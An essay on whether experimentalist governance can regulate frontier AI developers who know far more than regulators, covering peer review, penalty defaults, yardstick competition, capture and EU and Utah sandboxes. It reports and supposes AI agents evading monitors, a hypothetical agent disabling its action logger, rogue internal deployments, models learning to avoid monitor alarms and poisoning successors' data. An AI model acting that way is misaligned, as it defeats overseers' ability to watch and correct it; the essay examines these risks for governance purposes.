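# Can experimentalist governance supervise AI when firms know far more than regulators?

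## What experimentalist governance is, and what regulators do not know about AI

Experimentalist governance is a way of regulating activities that nobody yet understands well enough to write lasting rules for. A public authority and the organisations it supervises agree on a broad aim. Each organisation chooses how to pursue it, all of them report and compare their results, and everyone then revises both the aim and the methods. Scholars of law and politics have described such arrangements in nuclear power, food safety, child welfare and much of the European Union's rule-making. It is less clear whether regulators could use this approach to supervise frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, because these companies know far more about their models than any government does.

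The question became practical in late 2026. On 3 December the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies set deadlines for four goals of an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors will presumably begin with whatever the companies show them. A month earlier Anthropic had given METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, unusually wide access to its internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence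 the evaluators found most informative. The published finding, reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. A regulator writing rules for Anthropic would therefore be working from incomplete evidence about development that was accelerating.

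### Four elements, and one turn of the cycle

Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School and Jonathan Zeitlin of the University of Amsterdam developed much of the theory of experimentalist governance. Their *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (2011) defines it by four elements: (1) central and local bodies, together with outsiders with a stake in the matter, provisionally set framework goals and measures of progress; (2) the local bodies have broad discretion over how to pursue those goals; (3) in exchange, they report regularly and take part in peer review, which compares their results with those of others who pursued the same ends by different means; and (4) the participants periodically revise the goals, measures and decision-making procedures in response to the review's findings. A local body can be a national ministry, a hospital or a firm.

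Suppose a county wants to reduce injuries from falls in its six hospitals, but nobody is sure which precautions work. The county health office and the hospitals adopt this as a framework goal and agree to measure injuries per thousand patient-days. One hospital fits alarms to its beds, another hires more night nurses, and a third cuts back on drugs that make patients dizzy. After six months all six report their figures, and nurses and doctors from each hospital visit the others to ask the reasons for their choices. The hospital with the best figures turns out to have kept its frail patients in bed nearly all day, and many of them went home unable to climb their own stairs. So the county and the hospitals change the goal to fewer injuries with patients at least as mobile when they leave as when they arrived. They add a measure of mobility, drop the bed alarms, which the night staff had learned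 to ignore, and start again.

An ordinary performance target would have rewarded the hospital that kept its patients in bed. The visitors caught the problem because they knew the work well enough to ask about it. The method is attractive for AI because the county office never had to know more about falls than the hospitals did. The example is an easy case, though, because hospitals in the same county lose little by letting a neighbour look round the wards. Companies racing to build the same product have much more to lose from such visits.

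A hospital with poor figures may be reluctant to take part. To secure cooperation, experimentalist regimes often rely on what De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, call a penalty default, an unattractive rule or outcome that applies if the parties do not cooperate. In the county, any hospital that stops reporting might have to seat an attendant beside every patient over seventy-five, day and night. No hospital could afford that for long, and the county does not want it either, since wards would close. Unlike a fine matched to an offence, a penalty default takes away the parties' control over their own fate and imposes an outcome none of them favours, as threats of trade sanctions did in the early years of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

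De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel count five steps where Sabel and Zeitlin count four elements. In the extra step, which comes first, people who already broadly agree that they have a common problem discuss it before anyone sets a goal. The remaining steps match the four elements. De Búrca and colleagues require all five steps for a regime to count as experimentalist, but they don't require a penalty default, though one is often present. They also assume that participants know roughly what outcome they want and are unsure how to get there. That assumption is safe in the county, where everyone wants fewer broken hips. It matters more for AI, because a government and a frontier developer may both want to avoid a catastrophe and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a more capable model.

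Sabel and Zeitlin credit experimentalist governance with three virtues. It lets people adapt a general goal to local conditions, it organises learning by comparing different attempts, and it treats goals and means as provisional, so that participants can correct mistakes from one round in the next. They expect it to appear where nobody can define an effective solution before trying to reach it, and where no single actor is strong enough to impose its own. These are claims about design, and De Búrca and colleagues say they do not try to evaluate the successes or failures of such regimes. They also warn that people easily distort or corrupt human institutions, including these.

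### Where the idea came from

Experimentalist governance has its philosophical roots in American pragmatism, above all in the work of John Dewey. The founding article, *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998), takes from Dewey, Charles Peirce and George Herbert Mead the idea that means and ends shape each other, so that people discover what they really want while trying to get it. Dewey's favourite example was art, where the painter keeps rethinking the picture while painting it. The pragmatists also saw doubt as the surprise that follows when a settled expectation breaks down, and they thought the sensible response was for people to investigate together. The hospital that kept its patients in bed is a small example of such a surprise.

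A more immediate prompt came from private firms, at first in Japan, that coped with fast-changing markets by designing products jointly with other firms and exploring the possibilities as they went. Dorf and Sabel proposed that government agencies do something similar by setting performance standards from the best current practice. Agencies would learn what that practice is from the regulated firms, which would supply the information in return for freedom to experiment. Dorf and Sabel saw the beginnings of this in American nuclear plant regulation, community policing, child protection and military procurement. Tushnet (2012), in *Reflections on Democratic Experimentalism in the Progressive Tradition*, suggests that experimentalism descends through the administrative state of the Progressive era, which relied on expert judgement and later grew rigid. Experimentalists kept the agencies but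 stopped assuming that their officials would know best.

Sabel and Zeitlin then applied the idea to the European Union. In *Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin 2007), the typical framework goal is something like "good water status", which member states and EU institutions set together and national authorities pursue in their own ways. Sabel and Zeitlin traced the pattern through telecommunications, energy, drug authorisation, food safety, financial services and many other fields. In their study, the four elements are functions that are not tied to particular institutions. This matters for judging any AI rule, because a law can mention peer review without anyone comparing anything, and a regime can make the comparisons through a body with a different name. The essay *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* has since used the theory to examine how the EU's AI Act relates to regulation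 in the rest of the world.

### Neighbouring styles of regulation

Under fixed rules, often called command-and-control regulation, an authority decides in advance what firms must do and punishes those that do otherwise. Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), in *Experimentalist governance*, argue that growing volatility and uncertainty overwhelm this method in many settings. Under self-regulation, firms write and police their own standards, whereas an experimentalist regime makes them explain themselves to outsiders. Management-based regulation requires each firm to analyse its own risks and to plan and document how it manages them. Experimentalists often borrow this requirement and add comparison between firms and revision of the goals. In responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book of that name, the regulator begins with persuasion and moves up to harsher penalties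 if the firm does not cooperate. The severity of enforcement therefore changes with the firm's conduct, while the goal can stay the same.

Experimentalist governance has no sharp boundary. In their survey of the field, Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) group benchmarking and peer review with flexible enforcement, soft law and other ideas that researchers took up in response to a "perceived crisis of command". Several of these ideas share a belief that Scott states plainly in discussing corporate self-regulation, that the capacity to achieve regulatory objectives lies mainly with the regulated. Few people would dispute this of frontier AI, but they disagree about what a regulator should do about it.

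### Information asymmetry and uncertainty

Regulators face two kinds of ignorance, which call for different remedies. One is information asymmetry, where the firm knows something relevant that the regulator does not and can exploit the difference. For example, a chemical company might know that a filter would cost two million dollars, tell the agency it would cost eight million, and get a weaker standard. Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2015), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, describe the regulator's task as getting such facts from firms without giving them control over the rules. Economists call the failure to prevent such control capture.

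Uncertainty exists when neither the regulator nor the firm can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. Sabel and colleagues point out, for example, that drug trials are too short to show long-term effects and leave out people who have other illnesses. If a medicine that passed its trials later harms some of those people in a way no one had thought to look for, the company has hidden nothing, and a subpoena would not have revealed the danger in advance.

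A regulator can counter information asymmetry by compelling firms to disclose what they know, checking the disclosures and punishing lies. These measures don't help with a danger that the firm itself has not noticed. Sabel and colleagues give the regulator two other tasks to deal with this uncertainty. The first is to get firms to search their own operations for hazards and present plans that state the risks, the precautions, and how the firm will test those precautions and record the results. The second, needed because every plan will miss something, is to build an incident reporting system that records failures and near misses, traces their causes, warns others who might face the same fault and checks that the firm corrects it. Sabel and colleagues also make the bolder claim that rising uncertainty shrinks information asymmetry. A firm that does not know what its product may do has less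 of an advantage to exploit and more to gain from pooling what it learns.

A company can be unable to predict how its next model will behave and still know much more than any official about how its current one behaved last week. The company's uncertainty and the regulator's relative ignorance can grow together, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) combines them when it describes the core problem as "information asymmetry under uncertainty".

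Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows both asymmetry and uncertainty. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI had "not yet" sped up the company's research by a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public statement was not false, but there was an asymmetry because its readers lacked the number that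 would have shown them how close the estimate was to two. Yet much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's later assessment had several plausible readings, and METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Publishing everything would have removed the asymmetry but not that uncertainty.

### What the companies may know

Firms' clearest advantage over regulators is their knowledge of models that the public cannot use. In the spring of 2026 METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents working inside such companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge. Nobody could have established this by studying only released products.

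Companies also know how they use these models themselves. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's private code, write new code and launch training runs. A model with those permissions carries different risks from the one customers use, even if both began as the same model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to state, among other things, how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. At present outsiders learn such things when a company decides to tell them, as Anthropic did when it said that its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from a model called Mythos Preview.

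A company also knows what data it trained a model on and how much of that data other models wrote, but regulators do not. This matters because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a misaligned or compromised model could poison the data that trains its successor. The company also knows how its safeguards have failed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers, working with non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI put around their models, found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards whatever the request. Outsiders found these faults because the companies gave them access, and the companies then used the results to strengthen their defences. Companies need not share the faults that their own employees find.

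Near misses are even harder to see from outside. When a released product misbehaves, users complain, journalists write about it and independent researchers try to reproduce the fault. Kwon and Casper observe that there are no such signals when a model is used only internally. If an agent tries to evade a monitor and fails, the only trace may be in the company's logs.

Firms also know more than regulators about what a test result means. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that Anthropic based its case about the risks of automated research on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. The people who built a test suite know which tasks are too easy, which ones are broken, and whether the model seemed to realise that it was taking a test. An official who receives only the score has little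 idea how far to trust it.

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details about safeguards could help attackers, or the models themselves, get round them, and that rivals might speed up if they learned that a company had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. This still leaves a problem that Kwon and Casper call circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. For example, an agency cannot ask for a model's test results if it does not know the model exists.

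### Data, skill and computing power

Regulators know less than AI companies in several ways. People usually think of missing data, meaning records that the company holds and the agency has never seen. Requiring companies to disclose them can narrow this gap, and so can embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with almost the same access as employees.

An agency may have the records but lack staff who can understand them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies considerable challenges for EU member states in building the capacity to run regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Sending more documents to an agency without such staff may only lengthen its backlog.

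Testing also depends on computing power. Charnock and colleagues say that the more complex tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably and need a great deal of computing infrastructure. They add that a model's effective capability rises with the computing power it uses while it works. An agency that tests a model with little computing power may therefore measure something weaker than what the company runs every day, and a clean result would then be misleading even if everyone involved had been honest.

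Peer review could in principle make up part of the shortfall in skill and computing power, since rival developers have plenty of both, but it does not by itself give reviewers access to the data. In the county, the visiting nurses understood the work, needed no special equipment, and could walk onto the ward and see who was in bed.

Some people argue that regulators can supervise AI without knowing more than the companies, as long as reporting, peer review and a credible penalty default work. Opponents reply that companies will exploit whatever regulators cannot see, and that provisional goals make this easier. A third group wants governments to build independent expertise before they allow flexibility. The three groups disagree about whether companies hide dangers or fail to see them, whether rivals will expose one another, and whether reporting leads to lasting improvement. They also disagree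 about whether the threat of a penalty can make companies disclose facts that nobody can check, and whether reviewers can keep up with AI and reverse their own mistakes in time.

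## The case that regulators can supervise AI without knowing more than the companies

Supporters of experimentalist governance accept that a regulator will never know as much about a frontier model as the company that trained it. They think the regulator can still supervise the company, because the company doesn't understand the worst dangers either. Sabel and colleagues developed this reasoning for offshore oil and similar industries, before anyone had to supervise frontier AI developers.

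### Why shared ignorance helps the regulator

Their argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. A firm can exploit a regulator only where it knows something relevant that the regulator does not.
2. Under uncertainty, the firm does not know which hazards its product carries or which precautions will work, so on those questions it has little to exploit.
3. Each firm runs into only some of the hazards, while a disaster at one firm hurts the reputation of all, so every firm gains from learning what the others have found.
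4. A regulator can make firms search for hazards, share what they find and correct it, without knowing the technical solution itself.
5. Firms lose more by refusing to take part than by taking part.

Therefore, a regulator can supervise firms that know more than it does.

The second premise in particular has to hold for AI. Sabel and colleagues illustrate this kind of ignorance with the Gulf of Mexico, which has 50,000 offshore wells. Only 41 of them are high-temperature, high-pressure wells like Macondo, where a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010. An engineer can't tell from the failure records whether to put the chance of a blowout in such a well nearer to one in 50,000 or one in 41, because the records leave out things like the rock the crews drilled through. A developer about to let a new model run experiments overnight is in a similar position if it has records of millions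 of ordinary chats but only a few dozen overnight runs.

Some writers on AI think this ignorance is permanent. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats uncertainty as a structural feature of complex systems and argues that regulators should keep their rules provisional and adapt them to what they observe. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly warns governments against basing policy on a single forecast of progress through 2030. But the second premise needs more than general uncertainty about AI, because a company can be unsure about its next model and still know a good deal about its current one. Regulators have to ask the question separately for each danger, and the answer will sometimes favour the company.

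Sabel and colleagues themselves qualify the third premise. Large and capable firms may prefer to build their own reporting systems to avoid working with weaker partners or showing their techniques to competitors. Weaker firms may not want outsiders to see how vulnerable they are. Sabel and colleagues still expect even half-measures to lead to further ones, because each reveals enough to prompt the next, though often only after another catastrophe. Relying on catastrophes to learn about frontier AI would be very harmful.

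### What the regulator does instead of writing the solution

Suppose an agency supervises three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Each must file a safety plan before it uses a new model internally. In March, Birch reports that an agent instructed to save computing power switched off the program that recorded the agent's actions. The agent did no damage, and an engineer noticed the gap in the log two days later.

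The agency removes the details that would reveal Birch's methods and warns the other two. It asks each of them to report within two weeks whether its own agents could do the same, and how it checked. Cedar finds the same weakness and moves its recorder to a separate machine. Alder replies that it is confident in its existing controls, so the agency visits Alder.

The agency never had to decide where a recorder should run. Norway's offshore regulator refuses on principle to endorse particular solutions, so that firms keep looking for better ones. The agency did need the power to demand an answer and enough competence to recognise an empty one. It would also visit Cedar, even though Cedar has done well. Responsive regulation gives cooperative firms little attention, and Sabel and colleagues point out that regulators and other firms then can't learn from what the best firms do.

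### Giving reasons to people who can judge them

An official usually holds a firm to account by comparing what it did with what the rule required. This makes little sense if the rule was a guess that everyone expected to revise. In *New Architecture of Experimentalist Governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin propose that the firm or authority should instead give others a good explanation of why, given what it has since learned, it pursued the common aim one way rather than another. They draw on work by Nicolaides and colleagues on how EU countries carry out common policies. These researchers would give national authorities wide discretion, but require them to show how they considered the effects on others, explain their decisions, and face judicial challenge and preferably peer review. They value peer review because only peers know enough to evaluate the explanation.

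Suppose Alder keeps a model in service after its monitor has raised 300 alarms, and says that all of them were false. A civil servant could record that explanation, but an engineer from Cedar would ask how many of the 300 a person had read in full, and whether Alder had since trained the model in a way that taught it to avoid setting off the monitor. Alder would find it harder to give the engineer a bad answer, even though the engineer knows less about the model than Alder does.

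Sabel and Zeitlin don't expect peer review to work by itself. Participants could ignore its recommendations, take part only superficially, or arrange their information to look good. This is why they need the fifth premise, which the penalty default is supposed to make true. The idea of a penalty default comes from a 1989 analysis of contract law by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. If a seller who fails to deliver is liable only for losses it could have foreseen, a buyer with an unusual amount at stake has a reason to say so beforehand. A mill owner whose whole mill will stand idle without a new shaft will tell the carrier, and the two can then bargain over the risk, so the court can apply the rule without knowing anything about mills.

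An AI agency could try the same approach by barring a developer from using a new model internally until the developer produces safety evidence that its peers find convincing. It is harder to say whether the threat would get developers to disclose evidence that nobody else can check.

### What a comparison can bring out

Economists have a more exact account of how a regulator can use one firm's results to discipline another. In Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, the starting point is a monopoly with little incentive to cut its costs, because the regulator sets its price according to what it spends. Shleifer's remedy is to base each firm's price on the costs of other, identical firms. With N firms, the price for firm i is the average cost of the rest:

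p_i = (sum of c_j over all firms j other than i) / (N − 1)

The firm's own cost, c_i, does not appear in the formula, so the firm cannot raise its price by padding its costs, and it keeps whatever it saves. If it sells q units and must spend R(c) to bring its unit cost down to c, it chooses the c that maximises (p − c)q − R(c). It cuts costs until the last dollar saved costs a dollar to achieve, which is also where society would want it to stop cutting. The regulator gets this result without knowing R, which the firm could have misreported. Shleifer noted that Medicare, the American public health insurer, used a very similar method when it paid hospitals by type of case.

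The three developers show how this could apply to safety. The agency wants a person to review the riskiest actions of internal AI agents within a day. Alder reviews 40% of them and says that reviewing more would not be feasible.

| Developer | Risky actions reviewed within a day | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40% | 82% |
| Birch | 84% | 60% |
| Cedar | 80% | 62% |

If the agency let each developer propose its own standard, Alder would get 40%. If it used the average of all three figures, the standard would be 68%, and Alder could lower it by a point for every three points it took off its own figure. If the agency averages only the other two figures, Alder faces a benchmark of 82% that it can't change. It must either come closer to 82% or explain to people from Birch and Cedar why it can't. Alder would never have volunteered that 80% was feasible, but the agency has found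 this out without studying Alder's operations.

Comparing companies' reports can also reveal something that Alder itself does not know. Suppose Birch reports 30 near misses per million agent actions, Cedar reports 26 and Alder reports 2. Alder may be much safer than its rivals, or much worse at detecting near misses. The agency asks Alder to run Birch's detection program over its stored logs, and the program finds 28 per million, including 26 that Alder had missed. In *Pragmatic Collaborations*, Helper, MacDuffie and Sabel describe a similar arrangement between firms and their suppliers, which they call "learning by monitoring". Benchmarking and tracing errors to their root causes improve the product and make it harder for either partner to take advantage of the other.

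Firms need not settle for the average. Lefouili (2015), in *Does competition spur innovation?*, shows in a theoretical model that stronger yardstick competition gives firms more reason to invest in innovations that reduce costs. Safety is harder to verify than cost, however. Shleifer's regulator can see what each firm spent, whereas the AI agency has only the figures that developers report. Somebody has to audit those figures, because Birch has a motive to inflate its review rate, which raises the standard for its rivals but not for itself. The agency must also avoid punishing high counts of near misses, or developers will report fewer of them even if just as many occur.

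The small number of frontier developers is a more serious limit. If Birch and Cedar secretly agree to report 45%, Alder's yardstick drops from 82% to 45%, and they may expect Alder to do the same for them. Three companies can keep such an agreement much more easily than thirty. The developers' products also differ. Shleifer's scheme can account for differences between firms if the regulator can observe them, but Alder may claim that its agents do unusual work on a model no outsider has seen. Comparison also depends on variation among the developers. If all three rely on the same kind of monitor, and it misses the same kind of deception, they will all report finding none.

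### The EU's AI Act as an experiment

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Ben Crum of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam applies experimentalist theory to the EU's AI Act. Crum argues that earlier digital laws dealt with fairly familiar concerns such as privacy, while AI raises uncertainties that no list of specific risks can capture. The Act therefore contains few fixed rules beyond its prohibitions, a register of systems and some transparency duties. It mostly requires companies to manage risk, document what they do and justify their choices. Crum expects the Act to serve as a "laboratory of collective learning".

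Crum's best evidence is that the Act pursues two strategies at once. For AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing, providers largely certify their own risk management, and national authorities supervise them. For general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses, the European Commission's AI Office has nearly all the powers. It also oversees codes of practice that companies, public agencies, academics and civil society groups draw up together. Crum reads the combination as the EU keeping its options open, perhaps unintentionally, and thinks one strategy may eventually crowd out the other. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, but they are likely only after a long exchange in which the company can respond and correct the problem.

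This shows that the Act leaves room for learning, but not that anyone will use that room, and an open-ended law may simply be vague. Crum focuses mainly on how governments learn from one another rather than on how a regulator learns from companies. Crum also expects the AI market to stay fragmented, because customers can swap one model for another. Regulators could then compare many firms that build applications, but fragmentation would help them much less with the handful of firms at the frontier. Uuk, in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, credited lawmakers with adapting the Act but said the real test would come after 2 August 2026, when the Commission would have to use the tools it had built.

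### Leashes instead of guardrails

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum reach a similar conclusion about the regulator's knowledge through a different argument. They recommend management-based regulation over fixed rules, or "guardrails", because AI is too varied and changes too quickly for a regulator to know what to prescribe. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, won't prevent discrimination if a model can get much the same information from postal codes.

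Each company would have to keep its own risk plan up to date, and regulators or outside auditors could inspect the plan and the data behind it. The regulator would then not need to know as much about each firm's AI as the firm does. Coglianese and Crum discuss the self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night.

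Regulators can tighten or loosen a "leash" of this kind. Coglianese and Crum would impose closer monitoring, or even government approval of the plan, on systems that could do more harm or have already caused trouble. They cite reductions in toxic releases and foodborne illness under similar rules, though whether such gains last is a separate question.

Leashes alone would not make a regime experimentalist, because a regulator could impose them on twenty AI companies without comparing the companies' plans. Sabel and colleagues trace the difference to the problem each approach is meant to solve. Management-based regulation responds to firms that differ from one another and overlook cheap improvements, so requiring each firm to plan may be enough. Experimentalists worry about hazards that no firm can identify alone, so they want firms to pool their findings. Coglianese and Crum come close to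 this when they favour a mandatory central system for reporting AI incidents. But their case rests mainly on each company controlling its own system, so it depends less on rivals being willing to share information.

### What regulators have learned from sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox applies the same idea on a small scale. The law and economics case for it starts from the fact that both sides lack information. A company that sells software for sorting hospital patients by urgency does not know what evidence of fairness the authority will accept, and the authority does not know how the software behaves on a crowded night. In a sandbox they agree on a test plan, watch the results together and adjust. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, though it remains liable for any harm to others. This gives it some reason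 to be candid. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, adds that small trials bring rapid feedback and limit the damage from failure for both the regulator and the company.

Europe has little experience of AI sandboxes so far. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted five member states that were setting one up, four that had announced plans to do so, and 16 that had not communicated any plans. It considered Spain the most advanced, with a sandbox that opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems. Eleven of these systems had completed it by the closing event in June 2026, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026).

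The Spanish trial produced guidance that other companies can use. The country's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published two introductory guides, thirteen technical ones and a set of checklists, and described them as the result of the sandbox. The OECD records that participants, authorities and expert advisers worked on them together, and that they are not binding. So officials learned at least how to explain the law to the people who must follow it. The experimentalists would have stronger evidence if the trial had led Spain or the EU to change a requirement. AESIA has promised to update the guides when the EU amends the Act, but those updates would only reflect changes already made to the law.

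Utah set up an AI policy office in 2024 that can relax rules for a company while it tries out a product. The office's first such agreement covered a mental health chatbot for students. In 2025 the state passed H.B. 452, which tightened the rules on personal data and targeted advertising in mental health chatbots and gave responsible developers some legal protection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the agreement and a series of discussions with interested groups helped shape the statute.

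It is hard to tell how much the trial contributed to the bill. In *Policy Work*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attributes its influence on the bill to research and stakeholder engagement. Its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* lists a survey of licensed professionals, a listening tour, panels and focus groups. The University of Utah's SCI Institute likewise describes a statewide review that drew on clinicians and people with lived experience. Officials might have written much the same law without a sandbox, after talking to therapists and patients. A regulator of frontier models cannot do the same, because hardly anyone outside the companies has used the systems it most needs to ask about.

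## The case that companies will exploit what regulators cannot see

Sceptics think this dependence on the companies is the main problem. They argue that a regulator that learns about a model mostly from its developer will learn what the developer wants it to know, and that provisional goals give the developer a new chance to weaken the rules at every revision. Economists and lawyers made versions of this argument long before frontier models existed.

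### Two economic accounts of how firms get their way

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because they can use it, for example to keep new competitors out of a market. Existing firms gain a great deal from this, while each customer loses only a little, so only the firms organise. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* summarises Stigler's theory as saying that the primary motive of regulation is to promote private interests rather than the general welfare.

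A large AI developer might welcome a rule requiring six months of testing for every new model if it could withstand the delay and smaller rivals couldn't. Nobody would have to lie to the regulator, because most of the people who understand such tests well enough to advise on them work for the large developers and may sincerely believe in the rule.

Regulatory capture is hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss note that commentators blamed it for the financial crisis and the BP oil spill, and they find this plausible. But an agency can also approve a bad plan because it has too few staff or because nobody foresaw the danger. Experimentalists hope to make capture harder by involving more people. De Búrca and colleagues expect regular peer review and outside groups to hinder it, though they concede that a group may soften its criticism to keep its access to decision makers. METR has reason to soften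 its criticism because it sees internal data only with the companies' consent, but it still published its doubts about part of Anthropic's risk report.

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later analysed the problem as mainly one of unequal information. In their principal-agent models, a regulator (the principal) wants something from a firm (the agent) that knows its own costs better than the regulator does. Even an honest regulator then has to leave the firm some extra profit, which economists call an information rent.

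Suppose the agency wants Alder to have people review the overnight runs of its AI agents. Reviewing each percentage point of the runs costs Alder either $1 million or $2 million a year, and only Alder knows which. In return, the agency can give Alder earlier permission to use its next model. If the agency knew the cost was $2 million, it would ask for 50% and offer permission early enough to be worth $100 million, which just covers the cost. If it knew the cost was $1 million, it would ask for 80% and offer permission early enough to be worth $80 million.

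Since the agency doesn't know, a low-cost Alder will claim to have high costs. It can then review 50% of the runs for $50 million, receive a benefit worth $100 million and keep the difference. To get it to review 80%, the agency has to offer $130 million, made up of the $80 million cost and the $50 million that Alder could have gained by pretending. In general:

rent = (c_high − c_low) × x_high

Here c_high and c_low are the two possible costs per percentage point, and x_high is the percentage the agency asks of a high-cost developer. The agency can shrink the rent by asking a high-cost developer for less. If it asks for only 20%, the rent falls to $20 million, but four-fifths of Alder's overnight runs go unreviewed if its costs really are high.

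Laffont and Tirole used the same idea to explain capture. An official who finds proof that Alder's costs are low can wipe out a $50 million advantage, so Alder would offer favours or future jobs worth up to that much to keep the official quiet. Firms therefore have the most reason to corrupt poorly informed agencies.

Experimentalists can reply that regulators could compare companies, as Shleifer proposed. If Birch and Cedar can review runs for $1 million a point, Alder will struggle to claim that its own cost is double. Experimentalists can also reply that the model assumes a known task with a known purpose, while Sabel and colleagues are more concerned with latent hazards that independent firms produce together without meaning to. If Birch's agent becomes dangerous only when a customer connects it to another company's payment software, Birch may have no secret to exploit. But AI regulators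 will also deal with many hazards that everyone recognises, such as unreviewed overnight runs, and the economists' model fits those well.

### A developer that marks its own tests

A developer that designs, runs and reports its own safety tests can mislead a regulator without making a false statement. Suppose a developer called Alder has a model that can carry out a dangerous task in 30% of attempts. Alder gives it five attempts and counts the result as clean if the model fails all five, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. If Alder tries four versions of the test and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one clean result is 1 − (1 − 0.168)⁴, or about 52%. Alder's engineers may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because they may believe that the other three versions had bugs.

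Stigler would look earlier, at the agency's decision that five attempts were enough. Developers benefit from a low number, and they know the most about what a higher one would cost. An experimentalist regime reconsiders the number every year or so, and developers can argue for a lower one each time.

An engineer from Cedar would probably ask how many versions Alder had tried, but the question only helps if somebody can check the answer. The agency could check it, for instance, if Alder had to register each test before running it and the agency could compare the register with records of computer use. Peer reviewers who see only the finished report can't tell whether Alder ran one test or four.

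### What Ford learned from the financial crisis

Cristie Ford, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, sees promise in flexible regulation but has examined how it can go wrong. *New Governance in the Teeth of Human Frailty* (Ford, 2009) draws lessons from finance for "new governance", a family of flexible approaches that includes experimentalism. Before the 2008 crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let five large investment firms set their capital reserves using their own risk models. The seven staff overseeing the programme completed no inspections in the 18 months before one of the five, Bear Stearns, collapsed. Ford finds it incoherent that regulators delegated risk assessment because firms knew more than they did, but then failed to carry out the audits and close supervision that might have narrowed the gap.

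As Ford says, financial regulation was not new governance, so the financial crisis doesn't show that experimentalism fails. Some of the lessons still apply to experimentalism, though. Asking people to give reasons stops working when everyone wants the same answer, as they tend to in a market bubble. Banks also made their products hard to compare, arguably so that regulators would understand them less. A developer could do the same by defining "near miss" in its own way, which would ruin the comparison with Birch and Cedar.

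Ford also doubts that uncertainty favours flexible regulation. People facing uncertainty often settle for the first adequate answer or ignore evidence against what they already believe. This is a serious problem for the experimentalists' argument, which assumes that firms will want to learn about hazards they don't understand.

Another of Ford's cases closely resembles the plan for AI companies to hire outside auditors. When an American company settles a case with prosecutors or a securities regulator, it may have to accept a monitor who checks that it reforms. Ford and a co-author interviewed monitors and found that they did very different work under nearly identical agreements. Some examined the company's culture, while others looked only at technical controls. The monitors' reports were confidential, they did not share information with each other, and officials made little effort to learn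 from the results. The monitor often came to see the company as a client, the company wanted a narrow inquiry, and the prosecutors wanted to close the case. AI auditors could easily end up in the same position unless somebody compares their work.

Ford would strengthen flexible regulation with more and better-qualified staff, participation by a wider range of outsiders, and what Ford calls prophylactic rules. These are clear, deliberately broad requirements that protect something important until someone designs a better method. Ford's example is the rule that American police must read suspects their rights. For AI, such a rule might forbid any agent to alter the logs of its own actions, even if the developer's safety plan allowed it. Banks under stricter capital rules came through the acute phase of the crisis better, but Ford warns against concluding that rigid rules work better in general.

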